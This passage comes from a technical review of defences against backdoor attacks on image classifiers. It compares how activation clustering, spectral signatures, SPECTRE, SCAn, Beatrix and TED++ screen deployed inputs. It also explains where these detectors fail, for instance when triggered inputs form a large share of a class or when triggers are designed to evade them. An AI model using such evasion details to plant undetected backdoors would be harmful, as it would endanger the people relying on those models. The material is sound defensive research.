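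| CIFAR-10, BadNet (small patch) | 100.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 94.1 → 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend (faint overlaid picture) | 54.1 | 91.9 → 24.8 | 94.0 → 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet (slight warping) | 47.2 | 93.7 → 23.8 | 93.1 → 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 77.9 | 99.1 → 74.2 | 93.9 → 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10, average of 12 attacks | 81.1 | 97.2 → 13.2 | 93.2 → 92.3 |
| GTSRB, BadNet | 52.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 97.3 → 96.3 |
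| GTSRB, average of 7 attacks | 44.5 | 98.2 → 98.2 | 96.6 → 96.3 |

Xie and colleagues write that the first step is to gather "all inputs for each class", but they don't specify whether "class" means the predicted label. Their CIFAR-10 results show that it can't mean the true class. The detector flagged one cluster in one class, and the success rate of the BadNet attack fell from 100% to 0%. If the detector had sorted inputs by true class, the triggered inputs would have been spread over all the classes, and flagging part of one class could have stopped only about a tenth of them. The detector must have used either the predicted label or a test-set label that had already been changed to the target class. These labels are the same for triggered inputs on which the backdoor works but differ for misclassified clean inputs, so the experiment may not include the effect of clean inputs misclassified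 as the target class.

AUROC understates the detector's performance on CIFAR-10. Against WaNet, the detector stopped about 70% of triggered images with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. Any score that ranked the flagged images as most suspicious would have an AUROC above 60%, even if every misclassified clean image had also been flagged, but the reported AUROC is 47.2%. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues computed AUROC on a noisier, augmented version of the test set. Another is that they used the silhouette scores, which need not rank inputs in the same order as the final decision to flag a cluster. For a defender who acts on that decision, the success rate and clean accuracy are more informative than AUROC.

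By those measures, the detector brought the attack success rate below 20% for nine of the twelve attacks, including both clean-label attacks tested, whose success rates fell from 99.9% to 0.2% and from 82.7% to 14.2%. Sorting by prediction should catch clean-label attacks, because they work like any other attack at deployment.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude in their survey that many classical cleaning tools work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that vary by image. The Dynamic result fits this, but ISSBA's success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.1% even though its trigger also varies by image. Clean accuracy also fell by 4.8 points on Dynamic, which suggests that the detector chose a clean class in some of the three runs.

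The result without an attack is the most worrying for everyday use. Xie and colleagues' version always marks some class as suspicious and flags at least half of it, so it can never classify a batch as clean. With ten equal classes, it rejects at least 5% of clean inputs. The measured loss of 6.3 points corresponds to about two thirds of one class, close to the most uneven split that Chen and colleagues found in clean classes. Requiring a minimum silhouette score would reduce these false alarms but could miss some attacks.

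### Why the method may have failed on traffic signs

On GTSRB, the detector stopped essentially nothing. Hard-to-detect triggers probably don't explain this, since the seven attacks included BadNet, which the same detector stopped completely on CIFAR-10. On the same seven attacks, STRIP and SCALE-UP, which perturb the input, had average AUROCs of 79.0% and 62.7%, compared with 44.5% for activation clustering.

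The results suggest that the detector chose the wrong class. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images and 43 classes of equal size, about 98% of the target group is triggered. However 2-means splits this group, the larger cluster contains at least nearly half of the triggered images. If the detector had chosen the target class, the attack success rate would therefore have dropped by about half, even if the split did not separate clean images from triggered ones. It did not drop, so the detector must almost always have chosen another class. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on average, which suggests that the chosen class was usually one of the rarer signs.

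Two features of the test could explain the wrong choice, though this is an inference, not a finding of the paper. To be chosen, the target class had to have a higher silhouette score than 42 clean classes, rather than nine as on CIFAR-10. Some of those classes are small, which makes a high score more likely, either by chance or because a few photographs of one sign resemble each other. The target group may also have had an unusually low score. By the formula above, clean inputs that make up 2.3% of a group must lie about 5.4 standard deviations from the rest for 2-means to isolate them, compared with 2.8 on CIFAR-10. Otherwise 2-means splits the triggered inputs, which form a single cluster, and the silhouette score is low. The average AUROC of 44.5%, worse than chance, is consistent with this.

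If this explanation is right, the detector should do better on GTSRB when fewer of the inputs carry a trigger. With 1% of the batch triggered, triggered inputs would make up about 30% of the target group, and 2-means separates groups easily at that share. The detector would then have to flag the smaller cluster and still pick the right class out of 43.

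## Spectral signatures on predicted classes

Spectral signatures use the same data as activation clustering, the representations of every input in one class. The method scores each input individually instead of placing it in one of two clusters, so a defender can reject five suspicious inputs without rejecting a third of the class. The score measures how far an input lies from the class average along the direction in which the class varies most.

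### The algorithm for training data

Tran and colleagues train a network on the suspect data and then process each class separately:

1. Record the representation h of every example with that label, and compute their average m.
2. Subtract m from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the matrix's top right singular vector v, a vector of length one that points in the direction of greatest variance.
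4. Give each example the score ((h − m) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have poisoned.

The square in the fourth step matters because −v is as valid a top direction as v. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the projection without squaring it and flags only scores well above the mean. Triggered inputs could therefore get the lowest scores in the class, depending on which sign the software returns.

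Tran and colleagues took representations from a block of layers near the network's output because this removed the most poisoned images on average. Several other late layers also worked, but raw pixels did not. Pictures of birds differ so much in pixel space that a small trigger adds little to the variance. The trained network amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well.

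### A worked example

Suppose a digit model assigns ten images to class 7 and represents each image with two numbers. Eight of the images are real sevens, and two are eights with the trigger. The average of the ten representations is (0.6, 0.8), and their direction of greatest variance, v, is also (0.6, 0.8).

| Image | Representation | Position along v, relative to the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
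| Seven | (0, 1) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Seven | (1, 0) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Seven | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Seven | (−1, 1) | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Seven | (1, −1) | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| Seven | (−1, 0) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| Seven | (0, −1) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| Seven | (−1, −1) | −2.4 | 5.76 |
| Stamped eight | (2.4, 3.2) | 3.0 | 9.00 |
| Stamped eight | (3.6, 4.8) | 5.0 | 25.00 |

For the last image, subtracting the average gives (3, 4). The projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and its square is 25.

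The sevens alone vary equally in all directions. The stamped eights raise the variance along v to 4.8, compared with 0.6 perpendicular to it, so the top direction points toward them. A defender who assumes at most two poisoned images removes three, so they also remove the seven at (−1, −1).

### How far apart the two populations must be

Tran and colleagues define precisely when this works. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class, W the distribution of poisoned ones, and ε the poisoned fraction, which must be below one half. Let μ be the mean of the mixture and v its direction of greatest variance. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t > 0 satisfies both

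Pr over D of |(X − μ) · v| > t is less than ε

Pr over W of |(X − μ) · v| < t is less than ε

Fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond the threshold, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie within it, so more than half of the examples beyond the threshold are poisoned.

Their lemma gives a sufficient condition. If neither population has a variance above σ² in any direction, D and W are ε-spectrally separable whenever

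(distance between the two means)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

A finite-sample version replaces the 6 with 10 and holds with probability at least 9/10. The number of examples it requires grows with the dimension of the representation and with 1/ε.

A rarer trigger must move representations further to be detected, because the method finds the trigger only through its effect on the variance of the whole class. Along the line joining the clean and poisoned means, the poisoned examples add ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between those means to the variance. If this added variance doesn't exceed the natural variation of the clean examples, v will align with an ordinary difference, such as how slanted the sevens are. With a tenth as many poisoned examples, the squared distance must be about ten times as large to add the same variance, so the distance must be about three times as large.

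In the ten-class batch described earlier, triggered inputs make up 8.8% of the target group when 1% of the batch carries the trigger, and 0.9% when 0.1% does. The lemma requires distances of 8.3 and 25 standard deviations, respectively.

These figures are conservative. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, and in the worked example a threshold of 2.7 separates the two kinds of image perfectly even though the squared distance is 25, below the 30 that the lemma requires.

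In experiments, detection also falls steeply as poisoned images become rarer. SPECTRE, which introduces a successor method, reports tests that added images with a one-pixel trigger to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 clean images. The original spectral score removed 471 of the poisoned images when there were 500, 103 when there were 250, and none when there were 125.

Part of that decline would not occur at deployment. Training on fewer poisoned images also leaves a weaker backdoor, which probably moves representations less. Once the model is deployed, the backdoor's strength is fixed, so a triggered input's representation moves just as far however rare such inputs are. Detection still depends on triggered inputs affecting the variance of their group, though, and a single input barely does.

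### Two forms for deployed inputs

A defender can apply the method to predicted classes in two ways. The batch form collects inputs, sorts them by predicted label, and recomputes m and v for each group. The stored form keeps a mean and a direction for each class, then scores a new input with the pair for its predicted class.

The batch form needs no clean data and can adapt to a new trigger. It assumes that each group is large, that triggered inputs are a minority of their group, and that they cause its largest variation. Other subgroups, including clean inputs that the model misclassifies, can cause more variation than the triggered inputs. Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into one class and adding poisoned cars. The method removed every poisoned car in all eight runs, so it can still work when a class has two natural subgroups. However,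 each run had at least 250 poisoned cars, far more than a defender should expect when triggers are rare.

The minority assumption is needed because scores are measured from the group mean. If triggered inputs make up a fraction q of the group and their centre is a distance d from the centre of the clean inputs, the clean centre is qd from the group mean and the triggered centre is (1 − q)d from it. At q = 10%, the triggered centre is nine times as far from the mean as the clean one. At q = 50%, the two are equally far away and the score cannot distinguish them, however large d is. Above 50%, clean inputs get the higher scores. With ten classes, triggered inputs can make up 50% of the target group when less than a tenth of the batch carries the trigger.

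A detector with a stored direction can screen inputs as they arrive, and its scores don't depend on how many inputs in the current traffic are triggered. Its weakness is that it depends on where the direction came from. A direction computed from a contaminated training class, or from an earlier batch that contained an attack, should point towards the trigger, but the defender then has to assume that deployed triggers move representations in the same way as the earlier ones.

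This assumption can fail even for the original attacker. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) slightly altered images of the target class so that they still look normal but have representations similar to those of images from another class stamped with the trigger. The visible trigger first appears at deployment. A direction learned from the disguised training images might not match the direction in which the trigger shifts the representations of stamped images.

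If the direction is computed from clean data instead, it describes how ordinary members of the class differ from each other, and a trigger need not move inputs in that direction. In the worked example, the eight sevens have no preferred direction, so a direction computed from them could be at right angles to the stamped eights.

*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) nevertheless tests spectral signatures with this variant. The paper introduces an attack in which a learned generator produces a different trigger for each class, so the attacker can choose the target class for each input. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100%. The test computes the top direction v from a small set of clean samples, then scores 5,000 clean and 500 triggered samples. The score histograms for clean and triggered samples overlap heavily on all four image datasets. This is evidence against the stored form with a clean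 direction, but it provides little evidence about the batch form, where the triggered inputs help determine v.

Published measurements on deployed inputs are scarce, and most come from papers that propose an attack. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) plots the spectral scores of clean and triggered inputs for one randomly chosen target class in each of four image collections, and finds no clear distinction between the two. Xia and colleagues also used test images, but against an attack trained to make clean and triggered representations alike. Defenders therefore have results for triggers designed to avoid detection, but few for the simple patches on which the method originally worked.

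### Why the removal budget does not carry over

Even on a training set, the defender has to guess the poisoning rate to set the budget, as *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) points out in a test of spectral signatures on code-completion models. But a training set contains a fixed number of poisoned examples, whereas the number of triggered inputs in a stream keeps changing, so no single budget is right.

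Suppose the defender of a ten-class model assumes that 1% of inputs carry the trigger. In a batch of 100,000, the rule removes 1,500 inputs from each group, or 15,000 in all. Even if the scores rank every triggered input in the target group first, the results are as follows, for an attack success rate of 95%:

| Actual triggered share of batch | Triggered inputs in target group | Of these, rejected | Other inputs rejected, nearly all clean |
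|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 95 | 14,905 |
| 1% | 950 | 950 | 14,050 |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,500 | 13,500 |

The rule rejects 15% of traffic whether or not there is an attack, and lets most of a large attack through. False alarms increase with the number of classes. With 43 equal classes, the same assumption makes the rule reject 64.5% of all inputs, and with 100 classes the budget is larger than a typical group.

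In one comparison on training data in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), spectral signatures removed between 43% and 97.5% of the poisoned images across four attacks, but also about 17.8% of the clean images each time. A deployed service that rejected legitimate inputs at that rate would be close to useless.

The method also removes its full budget of images even when the scores contain no information. Saha and colleagues applied it to classes of 800 clean and 100 poisoned images, and told the detector which class was poisoned. It removed 135 images per class. In eight of ten experiments, all 135 were clean. A random choice would have included about 15 poisoned images, so these disguised images must have been unusually close to the class average along v.

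Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, found that the spectral scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped for the same attack on photographs and traffic signs. On traffic signs, even a linear classifier trained on images labelled as clean or poisoned was only 68% to 77% accurate. No single direction separates such images well, so a better removal budget would not have helped.

Restricting removals to one class would cut the false alarms in the table by about 90%, but the defender must first identify the target class. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) notes that the original evaluation assumed the defender knew the target class.

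A score threshold suits a stream better than a budget, because it can reject fewer inputs when there is no attack. SCRUB-FL, for example, flags scores well above the class mean. But the threshold shouldn't be computed from the batch it is applied to. Suppose the rule is three standard deviations along v. Triggered inputs increase the standard deviation of their own group, and if they make up a fraction q of it, their centre can be at most √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the group's average. At q = 10% this limit is exactly three. Once triggered inputs exceed a tenth of the group, or about 1.2% of a ten-class batch, most of them can stay below the threshold no matter how far the trigger moves them.

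If the defender sets the threshold using trusted inputs, they don't have to guess how many attacks will arrive. They score a few hundred clean sevens and choose a threshold that, say, 1% of them exceed. This fixes the false positive rate as long as new clean inputs resemble the trusted ones.

### SPECTRE

The top direction misses the trigger when clean inputs vary more in another direction. Suppose the sevens in a group have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction that reflects slant and 1 at right angles to it. The trigger affects 5% of the group and moves those inputs by 6 at right angles to the slant direction. The variance is then about 2.7 in the trigger's direction and 100 in the slant direction, so the original method ranks inputs by slant. It does this even though the trigger moves inputs six standard deviations away from the clean ones in the trigger's direction.

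SPECTRE corrects this by whitening the data, which means rescaling all examples so that the clean ones have a variance of one in every direction. To do this, it first reduces the representations to fewer dimensions, then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a minority of outliers. In the example above, whitening reduces the variance along the slant to 1 while the variance along the trigger's direction stays at 2.7, so the top direction is now the trigger's.

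SPECTRE also changes the score, using the QUE score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). This score has the form (x − m)ᵀU(x − m), where the matrix U depends on a setting α. At α = 0, the score is the squared distance from the mean, divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Values in between give extra weight to several high-variance directions, which helps if an attacker uses several triggers that move inputs differently.

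In the one-pixel experiments, SPECTRE removed 500 of 500, 249 of 250 and 122 of 125 poisoned images, a large improvement at low poison rates. It kept the removal budget of 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images, but applied it only to the class with the highest average QUE score.

SPECTRE can choose the wrong class. In the comparison of four attacks where spectral signatures lost 17.8% of the clean data, SPECTRE lost 0.1% but removed none of the poisoned images, probably because it chose a clean class every time. It can also fail when the target class is known. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) ran SPECTRE on the target class alone, against an attack on methods that compress a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE worked on some image collections but could not separate clean from poisoned samples on CIFAR-10.

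Whitening can also be applied to predicted-class groups, but robust estimation from the batch is harder because it requires a clear majority of clean inputs and many more inputs than dimensions. The one-pixel experiments had over 5,000 examples in the target class, far more than a predicted-class group from a small batch would contain.

A defender with a clean reference set can calculate the covariance from those trusted inputs instead of using a robust estimate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) whitens a test batch with the covariance of a trusted set, finds the batch's largest remaining component, and combines the distance from the trusted mean along that component with the overall distance. To adapt this to an image classifier, the defender would use a separate trusted mean and covariance for each predicted class.

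Measuring from a trusted mean also removes the failure at 50%. Triggered inputs cannot shift that mean, so they stay far from it even when they form most of the group. At α = 0, the defender can score each input as soon as it arrives, without a batch, because the score depends only on the input's whitened distance from the trusted mean.

SPECTRE can also use a threshold instead of a budget. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses such a version for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model. The analysis assumes that whitened clean data follow a bell curve. With unlimited data, the threshold lies between 2.4 and 2.8 standard deviations if the assumed poisoned share is 1%, and between 3.2 and 3.5 if it is 0.1%. A tenfold error in the assumed share therefore changes the threshold by less than one standard deviation,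 but changes the expected false positive rate about tenfold.

### Combining spectral scores with clustering

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines the two classic methods to screen medical images. The detector turns each example's spectral score into a percentile rank within its class, from 0 to 1. It also flags the examples in the smaller of the two activation clusters if that cluster holds at most 35% of the class. The fused score is the average of the rank and the flag, which is 1 for flagged examples and 0 for the rest.

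Examples flagged by clustering score at least 0.5 and all others score at most 0.5, so the spectral rank only decides the order within each group.

Tamang built the detector for training samples and ran it only on training data. He tested it on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays in two classes, and on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 square, and each setting had five runs. The attack success rate was at least 91.7% in every poisoned setting. All figures in the table are percentages, and the fifth column is a calculated limit explained below.

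| Data and poison rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack images flagged by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible spectral AUROC | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 3.7 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16.2 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 99.9 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28.0 | 99.5 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 96.3 |
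| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0 | 0.0 | 54.5 | 77.8 | 54.5 |

Percentile ranking causes nearly all of the spectral score's apparent decline on X-rays as poisoning increases. Ranking images within each class gives every class members at every rank, including classes without poisoned images. If poisoned images fill the top 28% of the target class, their average rank is 86%, so about 14% of the clean images in the other class outrank a typical poisoned one. This perfect ordering of the target class would give an AUROC of only 90.0%, close to the 89.4% Tamang measured.

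The failure on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate is real. Clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs, which fits the 35% cap, since half of the target class was poisoned. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral score collapsed, but it's probably because the score uses the class mean, and clean and poisoned images are equally far from that mean when half of the class is poisoned. The X-ray detector avoided the problem at the same poison rate because its data have only two classes, so poisoned images made up a smaller share of the target class, and the medical subject matter probably had little to do with it.

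Clustering also raised false alarms on clean data. In two of the five CIFAR-10 runs without poisoning, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, about 3% of the data. Each count could be the smaller cluster of a single 5,000-image class, at 35% and 30% of the class, just under the cap.

Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top tenth of its class. In one X-ray run, this cut the share of poisoned images caught from 100% to 61.7%. The target class had 1,449 images, so the rule could flag at most 145. All 145 images in the top tenth were poisoned, but the rule missed the other 90 poisoned images because they ranked lower. Like other removal budgets, a fixed percentile limits how many images can be flagged, regardless of how many are poisoned.

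Percentile ranks would be useful at deployment if the defender calculated them against stored scores of trusted inputs from the same class. For an input predicted to be a seven, a rank of 99% would then mean that it is more extreme than 99% of known clean sevens, and only about 1% of inputs in a batch without triggers would rank that high. Ranks within the batch always put a tenth of every group in the top tenth, whether or not the group contains triggers.

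The cap on cluster size prevents some false alarms in clean groups, but it fails on large attacks, just as TrojanVision's size rule does. Fusion can't compensate, because the spectral score loses its power over much the same range of attack sizes. Fusion is more promising for small attacks. At a 1% poison rate on CIFAR-10, where 9.1% of the target class was poisoned, it raised the AUROC from 93.4% to 96.8%. If 1% of a ten-class deployed model's inputs carried a trigger, triggered inputs would make up about the same share of its target group.

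## Detectors that compare one input with labelled clean data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures use the batch they are screening to estimate what a normal example of each class looks like. A defender with labelled clean data can compare an input with trusted examples instead, and needs the model's prediction only to choose which class's examples to use.

SCAn, Beatrix and TED all use the predicted label in this way. They differ in what they store about the clean sevens and whether they keep a record of earlier inputs.

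### SCAn's model of a class

SCAn, the detector from *Demon in the Variant*, treats a representation r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

The identity vector μ is the same for every member of a class. The variation ε covers factors such as pose and lighting, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for example, a smile should shift the representation in much the same way for everyone. The assumption is less natural for CIFAR-10, where ships and cats vary in different ways, though SCAn also worked there.

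This assumption lets the defender pool clean images from all classes to estimate a single covariance matrix S for the variation. A thousand clean images of 43 traffic signs include only about 23 of each sign, too few to estimate how hundreds of activations vary together within one class. In the paper's experiments, SCAn could still identify the target class when the clean images made up 0.3% of the dataset. It also worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were contaminated.

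SCAn then tests whether a class has one identity or two:

1. Assign the members of the class to two subgroups at random.
2. Estimate an identity vector for each subgroup, μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Compute v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), the direction that best separates two groups with covariance S.
4. Reassign each member according to its position along v, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments stop changing.
5. Compute the likelihood-ratio statistic J, which measures how much better two identities fit than one.

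With μ as the single identity of the class and μⱼ as the identity of a member's own subgroup, the statistic is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

A model with two identities fits even a clean class better than a model with one, so SCAn compares each class with the others. It rescales J, measures its distance from the median across all classes, and divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of these distances. SCAn treats a class as infected if its score exceeds e², about 7.4.

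The procedure resembles 2-means, except that it measures distance relative to the normal variation of clean images, as SPECTRE does. On whole datasets with ordinary triggers, SCAn and activation clustering both detected 95% of infected classes with no false alarms. On source-specific attacks, at the same detection rate, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean traffic-sign classes and SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15%.

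### SCAn on a stream of inputs

To screen a deployed model, the defender first fits SCAn to the clean images. The defender then adds each new input to its predicted class, and SCAn splits that class into two subgroups again. SCAn flags the input if the class scores above the threshold and the input is in the subgroup with fewer clean reference images.

The second condition is the fix suggested earlier for activation clustering's size rule. The trusted sevens show which subgroup is clean, even when stamped eights outnumber real sevens.

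On the stream of 4,000 images described earlier, half of them triggered, a threshold that caught 95% of triggered inputs gave a false positive rate of 0.20% on traffic signs and 0.19% on CIFAR-10. Catching 99.5% raised these rates to 0.74% and 0.34%. On the traffic signs, STRIP had false positive rates of 1.82% and 6.60% at the same detection rates.

SCAn's developers estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images to detect an attack. Ma and colleagues called this a severe drawback for security, because an attacker could get past an authentication system dozens of times before being caught.

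The formula for J explains the delay. If a class holds N clean images and m triggered ones, and the identities of the two groups lie D standard deviations apart, then J is roughly D² × mN/(m + N). With 100 clean images, J is about D² for one triggered input and about 33D² for fifty. By the rough rule for 2-means given earlier, a single triggered input would have to lie about eight standard deviations from the clean images to stand out from a meaningless split. With fifty triggered inputs, a distance of less than two standard deviations would be enough.

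The test stream contained 2,000 triggered inputs, too many for the overall detection rate to reveal this weakness. SCAn could have missed the first fifty and still caught 97.5%. A lower threshold can raise that rate by catching some of those early inputs, but it also causes more false alarms. An attacker who only needs to open a gate twenty times would be much harder to detect.

### Beatrix

Beatrix, from Ma and colleagues, looks for changes in how features occur together. It uses a layer in which each channel is still a small map showing where in the image a feature appears. If v is the matrix with one channel per row, the Gram matrix is

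G = vvᵀ

Each entry of a Gram matrix multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. One input activates the first channel as (2, 0) and the second as (0, 2), while another input activates both as (2, 0). Averaging each channel over the image, as many networks do just before the final layer, gives (1, 1) for both inputs. Their Gram matrices differ, because the entry for the two channels is 0 for the first input and 4 for the second.

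Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, which give more weight to strong activations. It raises the activations to the power p before multiplying them, then takes the p-th root. Ma and colleagues found little improvement beyond p = 4. With orders one to four, Beatrix computes 525,312 distinct numbers per image for a layer of 512 channels.

Thirty reference images per class are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size, so Beatrix treats each number separately. For each class, it stores each number's median and median absolute deviation (MAD) over the clean images. If the model predicts 7, a number counts towards the input's score only when it is more than 10 MADs from the median for class 7, and it then adds its relative excess beyond that range. The score is the average over all the numbers, including those that add zero. Because medians resist outliers, Beatrix could still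 identify the target class when 5 of the 30 images in each class were contaminated.

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix and their own implementation of SCAn on streams of 4,000 images, half of which contained a trigger. The false positive rates below follow from the recall and precision they reported. All figures are percentages.

| Data and trigger | SCAn, triggered inputs caught | SCAn, false positive rate | Beatrix, triggered inputs caught | Beatrix, false positive rate |
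|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, same trigger on every image | 88.0 | 4.5 | 99.8 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, same trigger on every image | 91.0 | 3.6 | 97.2 | 2.9 |
| Traffic signs, trigger varies by image | 83.3 | 38.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trigger varies by image | 28.6 | 44.5 | 99.0 | 4.8 |

SCAn did much worse here on ordinary triggers than in its original test, where it caught 95% of them at a false positive rate of about 0.2%. The implementations and models differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical, but a defender shouldn't rely on the original figures.

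Beatrix clearly did better, especially on triggers that vary by image. Its false positive rate is still a problem when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, a rate of 3.7% means about 37 false alarms for every correct alarm.

### Keeping a buffer or scoring inputs one at a time

SCAn keeps a buffer of earlier inputs, while Beatrix scores each input against fixed statistics. On a traffic-sign model, Ma and colleagues measured 13.58 seconds per input for SCAn and about 35 microseconds for Beatrix. SCAn would need 15 hours for the 4,000 test images. It spends most of this time refitting the class after every input, so a defender could save much of it by refitting once per hundred inputs, but would then detect attacks later.

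The buffer also makes SCAn's decisions depend on the order of the inputs. The same stamped 8 may pass if it arrives early but raise an alarm if it arrives after others like it. Misclassified clean inputs also accumulate in the buffer and can form a second subgroup. The defender therefore has to decide how long to keep old inputs, which affects both false alarms and misses.

In return, the buffer lets the defender notice a shift that many inputs share but that is too small to stand out in any one of them. Once a class scores above the threshold, the defender can also recheck its earlier members and find the triggered inputs that got through. This is too late to stop those inputs, but it may help to identify the attacker.

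Beatrix can combine these two approaches. An optional second stage collects its past detections and compares the flagged and unflagged inputs within each predicted class, using a kernel two-sample test. This test checks whether two sets of representations come from the same distribution, without assuming a normal distribution. If the two groups in a class don't differ much more than those in other classes, the flags in that class were probably false alarms. The defender gets an immediate decision on every input and a more reliable judgment on each class later.

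### TED and TED++

SCAn and Beatrix use a representation from one layer. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TED, which follows an input through the whole network. An 8 stamped with the trigger ends up among the 7s, but in earlier layers it should still resemble other 8s.

At each layer, TED sorts all the clean reference images by their distance from the input. It then records the rank of the first one whose true class matches the predicted label. If the nearest image is a real 7 and the model predicts 7, the rank is 1. With 50 reference images, five per digit, the ranks might look like this:

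| Input, predicted as 7 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stamped 8 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

An outlier detector trained on the rank sequences of clean images flags unusual sequences. The ranks don't depend on the scale of the distances, which can differ greatly between layers.

Ignoring distance is also TED's weakness. An input can lie far from every reference image and still have a 7 as its nearest neighbour, and so get the best possible rank. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by adding a distance check at each layer. It treats the clean members of each class as lying on a surface surrounded by a tube, whose radius reflects how far apart clean examples usually are. If the nearest reference image of the predicted class is further away than this radius, the input gets the worst possible rank,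 which is 50 in the example above.

In its last step, TED++ runs principal component analysis on the rank sequences of the clean images and keeps the main components. It then reconstructs a new input's sequence from those components and uses the squared reconstruction error as its score, which is higher for sequences unlike those of clean inputs.

Anyone who reimplements TED++ has to choose between inconsistent definitions of the radius. The formula sets the radius to the largest distance between any two of the input's nearest reference images in a class, and by default it uses half of that class's images. With two images per class, it uses only one, so the radius is zero and every input would get the worst rank. Le and colleagues nevertheless report good results in this setting. Elsewhere they describe measuring from the nearest reference image to its own neighbours, which doesn't have this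 problem.

### TED++ with five examples per class

Le and colleagues tested TED++ with ResNet-18, a common image network, against nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and four on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attacks included small patches, blended pictures, warping, triggers that vary by image and source-specific backdoors. TED and TED++ had five clean images per class, or 50 in total for CIFAR-10. IBD-PSC, one of the competitors, amplifies activations inside the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The table gives the average AUROC in percent:

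| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 77 | 60 | – |
| STRIP | 69 | 77 | – |
| IBD-PSC | 89 | 84 | 82 |
| TED | 83 | 91 | 69 |
| TED++ | 97 | 96 | 89 |

Le and colleagues call TED++'s performance "near-perfect detection", which describes its results against some attacks better than others. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 91.7% against WaNet to 100% against a source-specific attack. Its lowest result on TinyImageNet was 79.2%. They also report gains of up to 14% over the next-best method, but that figure compares TED++ with IBD-PSC on GTSRB. The next-best method there was TED, which was only about five points behind TED++.

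TED++ outperforms TED most when clean data are scarce. With two images per class, TED's average fell to 69% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on GTSRB, while TED++ averaged 95% and 88%. With 20 per class, TED++ reached 99% and 98%, so labelling a few more images is worthwhile if the defender can.

The test sets were probably very small. All nine AUROCs for TED++ on CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/2,500, as they would be with 50 clean and 50 triggered images, and eight of the nine F1 scores also fit those counts. With 50 clean images, each false alarm changes the false positive rate by two percentage points, so the experiment can't show whether TED++ reaches the rates below 1% that a busy service needs.

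Against the source-specific attack on CIFAR-10, TED++ ranked every triggered image above every clean one, yet its F1 score was 95.2%, so the errors came entirely from where the threshold was set. If the test used 50 images of each kind, TED++ caught all the triggered images and also flagged five clean ones, a false positive rate of 10%.

TED++ can also run when some classes have no reference images. If the model predicts one of these classes, TED++ uses the most probable class that has reference images instead. With 40% of the classes missing, the average AUROC fell from 97% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to 87% on GTSRB. Detection evidently depends on the comparison class, although a plausible substitute preserves much of the detector's performance.

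### Setting the threshold on clean data

All these detectors need a threshold, which is naturally set using clean images. Ma and colleagues repeatedly hold out part of the clean set, compute Beatrix's statistics from the rest, and score the held-out images. A threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores should flag about 5% of clean inputs.
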